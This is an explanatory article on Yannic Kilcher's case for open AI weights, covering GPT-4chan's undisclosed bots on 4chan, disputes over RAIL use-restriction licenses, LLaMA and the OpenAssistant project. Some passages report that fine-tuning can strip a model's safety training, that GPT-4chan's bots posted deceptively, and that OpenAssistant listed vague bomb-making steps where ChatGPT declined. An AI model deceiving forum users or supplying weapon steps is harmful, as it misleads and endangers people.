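# Yannic Kilcher's case for releasing AI model weights openly

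## Kilcher, open weights and the release of GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher is a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber who argues that anyone should be able to download and use the weights of AI models, the numbers a model learns in training. He grew up in northwestern Switzerland, took a PhD at ETH Zürich and has worked at Google AI Language. He also co-founded DeepJudge, a Zurich company that helps law firms search their own documents. In late October 2026 the company listed him as its chief technology officer, leading product and technical development. He told a DeepJudge interviewer that his doctoral work covered the robustness of neural networks, language processing, reinforcement learning and generative models. Most of his videos explain new research papers, and DeepJudge calls his channel the largest on machine-learning research.

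Kilcher has argued for open weights mostly during disputes, and often jokingly. He has quarrelled with the drafters of licenses that forbid certain uses of a model, defended the spread of Meta's LLaMA, and attacked both OpenAI's secrecy and proposals for government licensing of AI developers. He also helped build an open chatbot called OpenAssistant. The earliest of these disputes, in June 2022, was over his own model, GPT-4chan.

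### What it means to publish weights

A language model predicts which text is likely to follow the text it is given. Training adjusts its weights, billions of them in a large model, until the predictions fit the training text. Fine-tuning continues the training on new text, usually far less of it, which changes how the model writes without the expense of training a new one from scratch.

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, can filter or refuse users' requests and close their accounts. Publishing the weights gives up those controls, because others can then run the model on their own machines. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont and a critic of Kilcher, pointed out in Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) that GPT-3's guardrails ruled out the kind of bot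 he wanted, so he had to use an open-weight model.

Good behavior that a developer trains into a model may not last once others have the weights. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) reports that further training can undo a developer's work to reduce toxic output, even when the new data is harmless and the training has another purpose, such as adding a language. The developer also cannot take back a published model, because each download is a complete working copy that remains after the original is deleted.

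### GPT-4chan

Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model with about six billion weights, on a public dataset of some 3.3 million threads from 4chan, an anonymous message board. The threads came from the site's "Politically Incorrect" section, /pol/, where many users post racist, antisemitic and misogynist messages. In the video announcing the model on June 3, 2022, he called it good "in a terrible sense". He then did two separate things with the model, which much of the later argument conflated.

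Kilcher ran GPT-4chan on /pol/ without telling anyone. The first bot posted through a connection that appeared to be in the Seychelles, and more bots followed. By Kilcher's account, nine of them ran for 24 hours and made about 15,000 posts, more than a tenth of everything on the board that day. The total over a few days passed 30,000. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, describes users opening threads to work out who was posting so much, with guesses ranging from a government agent to a whole team. Blank posts gave the bots away. The model had learned from people who post pictures without text, but the bots could not attach pictures. After Kilcher switched them off, users kept accusing one another of being bots.

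He also published the weights on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. His Reddit announcement, *This is the worst AI ever*, linked to them, along with the dataset, code for running the model, and a website where visitors could try it. He did not release the software that did the posting. In the attached documentation, he warned that the model was very likely to produce hate speech and strongly advised against using it in the real world without strict limits, but this advice did not bind users as a use restriction in a license would.

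The fullest account of what happened next is by Andrey Kurenkov, then a PhD student at Stanford, in The Gradient (2022). Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release, but the site had no working way to "gate" a model by making people register or accept terms before downloading it. Hugging Face first left the weights up. Within days it rushed out a gate, and soon afterwards it blocked downloads altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and the site had lost control of the weights. One user had copied the files to GitHub and the weights to the Internet Archive, whose record of the upload, *GPT-4chan Model* (2022), is dated June 7, the day the gate went up. Kilcher's Hugging Face profile still listed the model's page in November 2026.

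### The truthfulness score

Kilcher's main scientific claim for the model, made in the video, was that fine-tuning on 4chan "measurably leads to a more truthful model". He was referring to TruthfulQA, a test on which GPT-4chan had scored slightly higher than GPT-J and GPT-3.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests how often language models repeat popular misconceptions, a narrower purpose than its name suggests. The researchers wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, and in a first round of drafting they discarded those that GPT-3 consistently got right. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a small version of GPT-3 answered with a remark about glass reflecting light, while the largest version said it would bring seven years of bad luck. Larger models imitate human writing more closely, including its superstitions, and in most of the model families the largest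 were the least truthful.

In the multiple-choice form of the test, the model assigns a probability to each of several listed answers, some true and some false, and its score is the share of that probability that falls on the true ones. Lin and colleagues found that no model did significantly better than random guessing, and most did worse. This makes small improvements hard to interpret. If a question has one true answer and three false ones, a model that gives each the same probability scores 25 percent. A model that has learned the popular misconception puts most of its probability on a false answer and might score 15 percent. If further training weakens the misconception, the score rises back toward 25 percent, although the model has learned nothing true. Kurenkov thinks this is the most likely explanation for GPT-4chan's improvement, since it also scored below chance. He adds that fine-tuning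 GPT-J on random strings should produce a still better result.

GPT-4chan also did better when it had to write out its answers. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would get a perfect score for truthfulness. They scored informativeness separately for this reason. A model that wanders off the subject, as posters on /pol/ often do, can therefore gain on truthfulness by failing to answer. The marking can also be done by an automated judge instead of people. That judge was a language model trained on the answers of ordinary models, and it may well have marked answers that read like imageboard posts wrongly.

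It is hard to say how seriously Kilcher meant the claim. Mellor reports that Kilcher admitted the result might reflect the test's shortcomings, and Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, reads the video as a critique of the benchmark. Kurenkov knew of no place where Kilcher had presented it as a critique. Two days after the video, when a critic accused him of designing a harmful model, Kilcher replied on Twitter that it was more truthful than GPT-3 by standard benchmarks. The result is fair as a criticism of the benchmark, but it does not defend the model. The criticism is also not very new, because Lin and colleagues had already published the below-chance scores.

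### The objections

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical doctor and AI safety researcher in Adelaide, made the most careful case against Kilcher, objecting to the bots as an experiment on people. He had exposed the users of a public forum, many of them teenagers by her account, to tens of thousands of discriminatory messages without their knowledge or consent, on a site with a known risk of radicalization. She wrote that no ethics board would have approved it, and that medicine has such boards because researchers have a long history of harming people who had little power to refuse.

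She objected to the weights for a different reason, which she explained in a Hugging Face discussion that KCramer had opened under the title *Decision to Post*. She opposed unrestricted access because Kilcher had just shown what one person could do with the model, but she saw nothing wrong with training a model on 4chan or studying how it behaved. She proposed the system that medical researchers use for sensitive data, in which applicants describe their project and sign an agreement before they receive the data. One such archive also requires a course in research ethics. Researchers could still have checked Kilcher's results under this system, which matters because he told Vice that he had posted the model for reproducibility.

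Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said the company would have tried to talk Kilcher out of it. But after much internal debate he had kept the weights up, because the warnings were clear and Hugging Face had disabled the box for trying the model on its page. He thought researchers could learn from the model about the limits of benchmarks and about a kind of text that already ends up in other models' training data. A commenter in the same thread pointed out that disabling the box stops people from generating one post at a time, while the danger lay in automated posting by people who had downloaded the weights.

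Later that month Liang and Reich (2022), two Stanford professors, circulated a public condemnation that 360 people had signed by July 5, among them Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and Meta. They wrote that Kilcher's deployment of the bot "does not meet any test of reasonableness", stressing that he had posted deceptively and had imitated speech from a board linked to white-supremacist violence. They accepted that someone might reasonably train a model on toxic speech in order to detect or understand it. They made no argument about whether he should have published the weights, so the statement is very weak evidence of what the field thought about open release, though it is strong evidence of what the field thought about undisclosed bots.

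Dustin Tran, a researcher at Google Brain, objected to the letter without defending the project. In Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*, he said he opposed the model's unrestricted deployment, but he called the condemnation of "a single independent researcher" "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour" when more civil and practical responses were available. Liang and Reich in effect answered that AI researchers had no agreed norms yet and so had to denounce clear cases. Tran has a point about proportion, since a letter with hundreds of names, many from the largest laboratories, puts heavy pressure on one person, but that point has no bearing on whether Kilcher acted well.

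### Kilcher's demand for a concrete harm

Kilcher defended each act differently. He told Vice that the bots were "a prank and light-hearted trolling", that he was not an academic, and that nobody on the board would notice a little more abuse. But according to The Gradient, messages on his Discord server indicate that an early aim of the project was to write a paper about the bots as a kind of Turing test.

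He was more exacting about the weights, asking Oakden-Rayner for "an actual, concrete instance of harm" that resulted from the model being accessible and that GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words" could not have caused equally well. He argued that the hard part was the posting software, which he had withheld, that most websites require logins, and that the model misbehaved too erratically for anyone to aim it at a target. When Kurenkov pressed him, he conceded that the effect of more information "is never exactly zero" but doubted that it was significant here.

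His critics answered that harm can be foreseeable before it is visible. Os Keyes, a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington, told Vice that someone who throws gas station cards over a prison wall has done something foolish before the first fire starts. Kurenkov compared the release to publishing a malware toolkit and then pointing out, days later, that nobody had yet been attacked. He also disputed that Kilcher had withheld what mattered, since a programmer with no AI background now had a trained model and the code to run it on a server. Others argued that the harm was real but, like air pollution, too diffuse to trace.

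The record since 2022 supports Kilcher's case for releasing GPT-4chan more than his critics expected. The AI Incident Database, which collects press reports of harm from AI, lists two reports under GPT-4chan. Both are news articles from the week after the video, and both are about Kilcher's own bots. His claim that others could do the same has also held up. A commenter on his Reddit post said they had fine-tuned a similar open model on another 4chan board about a year earlier, and by early 2025 the Hugging Face user v2ray had posted *GPT4chan-8B*, a newer base model trained further on 4chan data.

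Still, the absence of reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because an abusive post does not carry the name of the model that wrote it. Users of /pol/ caught Kilcher's bots because the bots posted at an enormous rate, from the Seychelles, and sometimes left the message blank. Someone running a downloaded copy at a human pace would probably never appear in a database of news stories. No one has traced any large harm to GPT-4chan's weights, and it is fair to conclude that the model added little to what a determined person could already do.

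That second point depends on Kilcher having made GPT-4chan by training a public model, GPT-J, on a public dataset. It doesn't apply to weights that can do something no public model can, and the developers who withhold their strongest models today are worried about worse things than insults. Early fears can prove wrong, however. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it worried about misuse, and Kurenkov, who criticizes Kilcher's release, writes that GPT-2 was not used to cause harm in the end.

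It is therefore worth asking of any release, however capable the model, what publication adds to what people can already do. A developer can investigate this part of Kilcher's demand beforehand. Nobody can give the instance of harm he also asks for until people have used the weights, and by then it is too late to withdraw them, as Hugging Face found within a week.

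## His case against Responsible AI Licenses

Kilcher had published GPT-4chan with a warning that users were not obliged to follow. By then, other developers were trying to make such warnings binding. In July 2022 BigScience, a volunteer research collaboration, released its language model BLOOM under a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which lets people use a model except for certain purposes. The Responsible AI Licenses initiative, which promotes these licenses, recounts in *From RAIL to Open RAIL* that it helped write BLOOM's. In August the makers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, released it under an OpenRAIL, a RAIL that also allows free redistribution and commercial use.

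That autumn Kilcher attacked both licenses in a video, *The New AI Model Licenses have a Legal Loophole*. In its description in his podcast feed, *Yannic Kilcher Videos (Audio Only)*, he calls such licenses "stupid, counterproductive" and warns of "a dangerous legal loophole".

### How the Stable Diffusion license works

CompVis, the Munich research group that developed Stable Diffusion, licensed the first version under the *CreativeML Open RAIL-M*, dated August 22, 2022. The license gives anyone a free, worldwide and irrevocable right to copy, change and distribute the weights. People may sell what they build or run the model as an online service, and the licensor claims no rights in the images they make.

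In return, users agree to avoid the eleven kinds of use listed in an appendix called Attachment A. Some restrictions depend on the user's aim, such as the ban on spreading falsehoods to harm others. Others cover a whole field whatever the aim, such as the bans on using the model to give medical advice or to produce information for law enforcement or asylum decisions. One forbids breaking the law.

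The license's restrictions also apply to modified versions of the model. If a studio fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on its own drawings and offers the result through an app, it may charge for the app and add its own terms, but it must include the eleven restrictions in its customer agreement and require customers to comply. A customer who receives the weights and passes them on has the same duty. The restrictions still apply if the studio trains a new model to imitate Stable Diffusion's output, because the license counts that as a derivative too.

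### The freedom to run a program

Kilcher begins with what his outline calls open-source software's "dilemma of bad usage and restrictions", and links to two essays from GNU, the project that started the free-software movement. The movement defines free software by four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study it, to redistribute it, and to distribute modified versions. In one essay, Richard Stallman, the movement's founder, compares a program to a pen. He argues that a pen's maker should have no power over what people write with it, even though they can write terrible things. He adds that developers who disapprove of a use can decline to build features for it.

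Advocates of RAIL accept that use restrictions conflict with the four freedoms. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, call the contradiction "obvious" but think the risk of misuse justifies the loss. Stallman's comparison does fit an image generator less well than a text editor, because the generator supplies most of the skill. That is a reason to worry about what a model can do, but it doesn't settle whether a license can control it.

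The free-software position also has a practical basis. Developers build on one another's work, so if every author forbids whatever they dislike, a product with many components inherits all the prohibitions. McDuff and others had already addressed this problem in an earlier paper, *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024). They collected 77 clauses from seven licenses and reduced them to 22 kinds. They proposed standard wording and built an online generator that assembles a license from ready-made clauses. Standard wording makes the restrictions easier to combine, but a developer still has to obey every one of them.

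The next part of the video is headed "Good applications, bad applications", and Attachment A shows how hard it is to sort them. A lawyer who used the model to illustrate an asylum seeker's appeal would arguably be producing information for an asylum process, which the license forbids. The drafters, though, were presumably thinking of governments that predict who will commit fraud. The medical restriction makes no exception for a tool that doctors have tested and found safe. Because every later developer has to repeat the list of restrictions, one that made sense for a crude model in 2022 also binds whoever improves it.

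A lawyer who reviewed the RAIL licenses for Sonar, which makes tools for checking software, had a similar complaint. Criminal and product-liability laws run to hundreds of pages, and the court decisions interpreting them run to thousands more. A one-page version is bound to forbid some harmless things and miss some harmful ones.

### The loophole

Kilcher's outline does not name the clause that contains the loophole, but clause 7 is by far the most likely candidate. It lets the licensor restrict uses that violate the license, "update the Model through electronic means", and alter the model's output through updates. Users must also "undertake reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model". The licensor needs a violation to restrict a use but not to update the model. A licensor who disliked a use that Attachment A permits could therefore release a version that no longer supports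 it, and users would have to make reasonable efforts to adopt that version.

Sonar's reviewer called this "in some ways the most radical clause in the license". The reviewer thought many companies would object to an outsider controlling their running systems even more than to the ethical restrictions. The license also leaves unclear what happens if the update deliberately blocks a function that a user has added.

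Downloaded weights are stored on the user's own machine, so the licensor cannot change them remotely unless the user runs them through software that connects to the licensor. In practice, the clause therefore depends on the duty of reasonable efforts. Stable Diffusion 2, which Stability AI released in November 2022, is a good test. Fortune (2022) reported that the new version would no longer imitate named artists such as Greg Rutkowski and made sexual images and pictures of celebrities harder to produce. Suppose an illustrator is content with version 1 and uses artists' names to sketch ideas. Does clause 7 oblige her to switch?

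She has a good case for keeping her current version. The license defines the model as the weights that accompany the license. Version 2 came with a new text encoder, the part that turns a written prompt into numbers, and with its own license, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected* describes. She could argue that it is a different model and not the latest version of hers. Even if a court disagreed, someone who owes "reasonable efforts" can generally take account of their own legitimate interests. Trying version 2 and finding that it could not do her work might well meet that duty.

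The licensor could answer that clause 7 makes no exception for updates that remove abilities, and that downloading a free model which runs on a single graphics card costs the user almost nothing. This answer would be stronger for a minor update that only fixed a fault, since she would have little excuse for refusing it. But it is hard to say what she would lose by refusing, because the license sets no penalty for staying with an old version and describes her right to copy the model as irrevocable, although subject to its terms.

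"Dangerous" therefore seems too strong a word for an individual user. A company that builds a product on the model has more reason to worry, because it would have to plan around a duty without knowing how far it extends. The license also does little to bind its own author. Sonar's reviewer pointed out that a developer with enough money can retrain a model from scratch, which ordinary users can't afford to do, and may then be free of the old terms.

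### Two licenses with nearly the same name

Right after describing the loophole, Kilcher presents his own license, OpenRAIL++, which he posted on his website. Stability AI then released the weights of Stable Diffusion 2 under the CreativeML Open RAIL++-M license, dated November 24, 2022. AboutCode, which keeps a public catalog of software licenses, reproduces the text under the title *BigScience Open RAIL-M2 License*.

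In this version, clause 7 is still headed "Updates and Runtime Restrictions", but it no longer covers updates or requires users to use the latest version. The licensor keeps the right to restrict uses that violate the license, "remotely or otherwise". Stability AI also kept all eleven use restrictions and the duty to pass them on.

Only the name and the timing suggest that Kilcher influenced the change. His video links to Stable Diffusion 1.5, which came out on October 20, and it comes before an episode in his feed about Cicero, a game-playing system that Meta announced on November 22, so it probably appeared shortly before the new license. However, Sonar's reviewer was objecting to the same clause at about the same time, and any company wanting to build on the model had an obvious reason to complain. If Stability AI was responding to Kilcher, it gave way on the loophole but kept the restrictions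 he had called stupid.

### Whether copyright covers weights

The longest part of the video, about nine minutes, is headed "This has nothing to do with copyright". Copyright matters here because a RAIL is mainly a copyright license. Copying a protected work requires the owner's permission, so the owner can attach conditions to that permission. If copyright does not protect weights, nobody needs permission to copy them, and the conditions lose their main legal basis.

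Kilcher links to pages about which works qualify for copyright and to a law firm's note that works created by AI do not. A related question is whether model weights qualify, since people write the training code and choose the data but an automatic process sets the numbers. Sonar's reviewer considered this unsettled because deciding how to train a model involves some creativity, but the result looks more like data than expression. The reviewer's first defense against a claim under the license would probably be "that I don't need a license at all".

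A licensor without copyright could still rely on contract. Someone who accepts the terms before downloading a model has arguably made a promise the licensor can enforce, but someone who gets the same file from a friend may have promised nothing. The duty to pass on the restrictions is meant to prevent this, but it fails as soon as one person shares the weights without the terms.

Even if copyright protects the weights, it mainly governs copying, adapting and distributing them, whereas Attachment A governs what people do with a copy they already have. A court would have to decide whether a user who gives medical advice with the model has infringed copyright or merely broken a promise, and the remedies for the two can differ greatly.

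Someone also has to sue to enforce a RAIL. In *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell imagines that BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and a third party misuses the improved version. By default, only an owner of the intellectual property can sue. That could be BigScience or the other company, depending on who contributed what, but not the victim of the misuse. Mitchell points to a lawsuit by the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that had bought televisions from the manufacturer Vizio and argued that, as a buyer, it could enforce the license of the software inside them. If courts accept that kind of argument, more people could enforce a RAIL. As of late 2024, no developer had gone to court over forbidden uses of a model, and the only sanctions had been account suspensions on developers' own platforms.

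### What the restrictions achieve

*Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, the Open Source Initiative's summary of a discussion with two of the licenses' creators, says the creators wanted more than a basis for lawsuits. They also wanted the field to regulate itself and develop norms after episodes such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Before 2022, developers usually controlled a powerful model by sharing it only with trusted partners. A RAIL gives a cautious developer another option, and someone who wants open weights has reason to welcome it if the developer would otherwise have released nothing. Kilcher's objections are much stronger when the developer would have published the weights anyway.

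Sonar's reviewer gives the most useful account of who would obey the licenses. The ban on medical advice should have some effect, because hospitals and makers of medical devices employ people to read licenses, but the ban on harassment will probably have none, because habitual harassers don't read them. So the licenses may well prevent careless use by respectable organizations, which is a benefit if a hospital was about to rely on a model that invents facts, but they do very little to stop malicious use. Kilcher's word "counterproductive" fits cases where a careful organization gives up a good use while a malicious user carries on as before.

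Stability AI also relied on more than its license. The license of version 1 already forbade exploiting minors, yet the company removed sexual images from the training data for version 2. Fortune reported that its founder, Emad Mostaque, told users the company had to choose between preventing pictures of children and preventing pornographic ones. Removing the images is close to Stallman's advice to leave out a feature instead of policing its use. It has limits too, because anyone can keep using version 1 or fine-tune version 2 on the missing material.

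Use restrictions have become common, but most licensed models don't have them. In 2025 McDuff and colleagues analyzed 1.7 million model repositories on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a license. They found use restrictions in 12.1 percent and ordinary open-source licenses, such as MIT and Apache, in 61.5 percent. These must be percentages of the licensed models, since 61.5 percent of all the repositories would be over a million. The 12.1 percent is a broad count that includes Meta's license for Llama and Google's for Gemma.

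McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as increasing, which is true of the number of models. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* counted about 41,700 repositories with such licenses in January 2024, and 12.1 percent of the later total is roughly 78,000. But the share seems to have fallen, since the earlier study found it above 20 percent. Several large families of open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi, carry no use restrictions. Some developers now require credit instead. The programmer Simon Willison noted in January 2026 that the license for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, added one condition to the standard MIT text, requiring very large businesses to display the model's name in their products.

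Nobody knows how many users comply with the licenses. Duan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that breaches of model licenses are a growing problem, and they blame terms borrowed from software licenses that suit models badly. McDuff and colleagues, who support use restrictions, write that tools for tracking adherence are "severely lacking" and suggest public complaint systems, fingerprints that identify a model, and watermarks in its output. Scanning software can find where a licensed model is running but is much worse at detecting how it is being used. A watermark could show that a picture came from Stable Diffusion, but an investigator would still have to learn what the picture was for.

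## His support for LLaMA and his work on OpenAssistant

When Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023, it tried to restrict who got the weights, whereas the RAILs restricted what people could do with weights they already had. Applicants had to fill in a form and, according to Wolfe's *Beyond LLaMA*, agree not to use the models commercially and to put the same license on any model they derived from them. About a week later, someone posted the weights of every version online. In its article *OpenAssistant*, the German technology site heise called such copies pirated and said they were in a legal gray area.

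LLaMA attracted people outside the large laboratories because it was small for its ability. In a March 2 video on the paper *LLaMA*, Kilcher explained that Meta had trained its models for longer and on more data. The version with 13 billion weights fits on a single graphics card, and it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on most benchmarks.

Kilcher discussed Meta's policy that November, after the release of Llama 2, in the *OpenAssistant* episode of the Super Data Science podcast. He found it strange that Facebook was "becoming the most open company" while OpenAI was becoming the most closed, and he called the amount of open work from Meta "really cool". He thought researchers such as Yann LeCun had pushed for openness inside the company, but he also saw two commercial motives. People who build applications with Meta's free tools may later offer them on Meta's platforms. Free models also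 take business from OpenAI and Google, because a customer who finds Llama 2 good enough will not pay for a larger model.

He was much gentler about Meta's license than he had been about the RAILs. When the podcast's host remarked that Meta's "open source" belonged in quotation marks because the company gave away only weights, Kilcher replied that some of his own project's models used LLaMA and so had to "replicate that license". In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative objects that Llama 2's terms discriminate against some users and some fields of work, which is close to Kilcher's complaint about Stable Diffusion. His two positions are compatible if he thinks restricted weights are worse than free ones but better than none, though he did not make that argument in the interview.

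### An open ChatGPT

OpenAssistant began in December 2022, shortly after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. According to The Decoder, Kilcher, Huu Nguyen, Christoph Schuhmann and the developer Andreas Köpf founded the project. They worked with LAION, a nonprofit whose image datasets had helped train Stable Diffusion. Krohn's *OpenAssistant* (2023) credits Kilcher with leading the development, but Kilcher told Krohn that he was "mostly the noisemaker" and that others had done considerably more of the work.

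OpenAssistant tried to supply the human data that open developers needed to turn base models into assistants. A base model, which has learned only to continue text, may respond to a question with more questions. OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT paper had shown that a model becomes a useful assistant if people write examples of good replies and rank the model's attempts. Kilcher said that open developers had neither suitable base models nor, more importantly, the human data. Some were generating data with ChatGPT, but he wanted people to write it.

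Volunteers created the OpenAssistant conversations on a website that split the work into small tasks. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes the process in detail. A volunteer wrote an opening prompt, and others checked it for spam and unsuitable content. Because writing prompts was particularly popular, a lottery limited how many went forward. Several people then replied as the assistant, often after looking things up. Others continued as the user, perhaps with a follow-up question or a change of subject. Since each message could receive several replies, the result was a "conversation tree", in which every path from the opening prompt is one possible conversation.

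Volunteers also rated messages for qualities such as helpfulness and rudeness, and ranked competing assistant replies from best to worst. The software merged the rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs. Suppose two people rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. All three put C last and two put A above B, so the merged order is A, B, C. Majorities can also form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The method accepts the strongest majorities first and skips any that would complete the circle.

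More than 13,500 volunteers took part. The dataset contains 161,443 messages in 66,497 trees and 35 languages, along with 461,292 quality ratings. But 52,159 of the trees consist of a single prompt that nobody had yet answered, and only 10,968 were complete, with an average of about eight messages each. Most of the messages are in English or Spanish, and a few very active users wrote much of the text. About nine in ten of the contributors who answered a survey on the project's Discord server were men, and the median age was 26. Köpf and colleagues warn that models trained on the data may reflect the values of this group.

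### From conversations to a chatbot

The team followed OpenAI's three-stage method. In the first stage, developers fine-tune a base model on the conversations so that it learns to answer as the volunteers did. They then use the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rank a reply. Finally, the chatbot generates new replies, and developers train it to produce more of the kind that the reward model scores highly. The chatbots that OpenAssistant released in April 2023 had been through only the first stage.

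When the team later completed all three stages with a LLaMA-based model, the results were mixed. It was rated 1068 in one chatbot comparison, against 979 for a version with only the first stage, but it scored 0.15 on a programming test, against that version's 0.20. Köpf and colleagues suspect that the rankings were part of the cause. OpenAI's raters had ranked the model's own replies, but OpenAssistant's volunteers had ranked replies written by people, so the reward model had never learned which of the chatbot's own mistakes to penalize.

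The team presented this work as a way to open up research on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend. Kilcher used the word more narrowly on the podcast, where he said he was "a big fan" of alignment in the sense of an assistant that understands what its user wants and does the right amount of work. He said he did not know how to engage with the discussion about keeping AI from destroying humanity, which turned into philosophy almost at once.

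### The comparison with ChatGPT

In their April preprint, *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) reported that people liked their chatbot's answers almost as much as those of GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. They had built the chatbot by fine-tuning Pythia-12B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. They gave both models the same 22 prompts and showed participants pairs of answers in random order, without the models' names. They collected 348 submissions and 7,042 comparisons. After they dropped ties, about a sixth of the total, OpenAssistant had won 48.3 percent of the comparisons and GPT-3.5-turbo 51.7 percent.

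The average conceals enormous differences between prompts:

| Prompt | OpenAssistant's share of votes, without ties |
|---|---|
| A ritual for summoning spirits | 95% |
| How effective a painkiller is, from 1 to 10 | 84% |
| How to build a bomb | 72% |
| Why Shakespeare is renowned | 50% |
| Writing a Python program | 30% |
| Finding the fault in a piece of code | 11% |
| The consequences of time travel | 8% |

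OpenAssistant did best where GPT-3.5-turbo refused or hedged. Asked about a bomb, OpenAssistant advised against the idea but still listed some vague steps, while GPT-3.5-turbo declined. Heise calculated that OpenAssistant's share would fall to about 40 percent without some of these outliers, and reported that the AI researcher Jeremy Howard considered the claim to rival GPT-3.5-turbo exaggerated. Leaving out all six prompts on which OpenAssistant won more than 70 percent reduces its share to about 34 percent. This figure is a better guide to how the two compared when both tried to answer, but it is too harsh as an overall score because a chatbot that refuses harmless questions is less useful.

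The preprint's margin of error, 1.28 percentage points, is misleadingly small because it accounts for chance in the votes but not for the choice of prompts. Treating the 20 prompts with published results as a sample of what people ask gives a margin of about 12 points. The participants were not a random sample either, because the team recruited them through its own Discord server and social media. They chose the answer they preferred, and a fluent answer can win despite being wrong. OpenAssistant's description of GLaDOS, the villain of the Portal video games, mentioned a game that its maker never released, but still beat the rival answer by 152 votes to 128.

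Köpf and colleagues left the study out of the version they published later that year at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They reported standard benchmarks instead, and wrote that large gaps to ChatGPT remained on some of them. On the programming test, ChatGPT scored 0.72 and the Pythia-based model scored 0.10. Fine-tuning barely changed Pythia's average on general language tests, which went from 60.33 to 60.28, an exception to their claim of consistent improvement over the base models. A later comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis also makes near-parity in April 2023 hard to believe. On its combined scale, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, while the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, a much larger and newer model than Pythia-12B, scored 39.9.

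### How open the models were

The preprint described OpenAssistant as the first "fully open-source" large model of its kind trained on human data. "Fully open-source" fits the Pythia-based model fairly well. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Open Assistant* entry, anyone can obtain the base model's training data and weights, the volunteers' conversations, the fine-tuned weights and the training code, under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. "Human data" needs more qualification, because the team had also trained the version in the preference study on Alpaca, a dataset that Stanford researchers generated with a language model. The claim to be first is also doubtful. On release day, Stanley (2023), one of the developers, claimed only that it was the most capable fully open model of its type, and named Databricks' Dolly as another.

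Stanley wrote that models derived from LLaMA were "not fully open-source", and that OpenAssistant's own LLaMA-based models would be available for research only. Meta's terms also kept the team from posting the model files directly, so it planned to publish "weight deltas". In the simplest form of this method, a developer subtracts each of Meta's original weights from the corresponding fine-tuned weight and publishes the differences. The differences are useless without the original weights, but anyone who has those can add the two together to recover the chatbot. heise reported that OpenAssistant intended to use XOR, which serves the same purpose but works on the individual bits of the files.

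After the leak, this did little to keep the models from anyone willing to use a pirated copy of LLaMA. It mainly allowed the team to respect Meta's license, and it left law-abiding users and businesses worse off than everyone else. The public may also have been confused about what was open. Visitors to OpenAssistant's website in April chatted with a LLaMA-based model of 30 billion weights, while the preference study used a smaller, Pythia-based model that anyone could use commercially.

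### The end of the project

Kilcher announced in a video on October 24, 2023, that OpenAssistant was closing. According to Willison, in *OpenAssistant is Completed*, the team declared the project a success because others had used its data to train their own models, but could no longer justify the effort of running the servers and moderating contributions. LAION published a second and final version of the dataset.

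Kilcher had always given the data priority over the models. On the podcast he called the models fun but said that other people could train models too, and that "what lives on" was the data. OpenAssistant's experiments support him. The team used the volunteers' conversations to fine-tune Pythia, LLaMA and Falcon, a newer model from the United Arab Emirates, and could have done the same with each new base model. The chatbots soon became outdated, since much of a chatbot's ability comes from its base model.

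OpenAssistant's chatbot did not catch up with ChatGPT, but that does not make the project a failure, because it did produce a public dataset. Kilcher had written in his April announcement, *OpenAssistant RELEASED! The world's best open-source Chat AI!*, that AI's future depended heavily on public datasets and models. On release day Stanley had mentioned preparing text to train a large language model from scratch, but when the project ended six months later, its chatbots still ran on other people's base models.

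### Relying on companies for base models

Volunteers can write conversations, but they cannot supply the computing that a large base model needs. Even for fine-tuning, OpenAssistant relied on computing donated by a company, Redmond AI. Kilcher acknowledged that individuals had less room to contribute now that giant companies and entire states were building models. He thought individuals' strength lay in "making creative use of the stuff that is released". His favorite example was from 2021, when OpenAI announced DALL·E, an image generator, and CLIP, a model that judges how well a picture matches a description. OpenAI released weights only for CLIP. Hobbyists made their own image generator by using those weights to steer other image software toward a written description.

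The example supports his faith in open communities, but it also shows how much they depend on others. The hobbyists could do this because OpenAI had chosen to publish part of its work. Kilcher attributed Meta's openness to its current business interests, which suggests that such choices can change. He also compared technology companies to soccer clubs that keep their names while replacing all their players every few years. If Meta had changed its policy, OpenAssistant would have kept the LLaMA weights it already had, but it would have been left with an aging model and no means of building a successor.

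Since 2023 more developers have begun releasing open-weight models, which makes a community less vulnerable to the decisions of any one of them. Several of the strongest now come from China, where developers have their own business reasons for releasing weights. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that demand for Kimi K3 exhausted the computing capacity of its developer, Moonshot AI, within three days of its launch in July. Publishing the weights lets other organizations run the model on their own machines, which spreads it further than Moonshot could alone. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term future of open models as depending more on economics than on ability.

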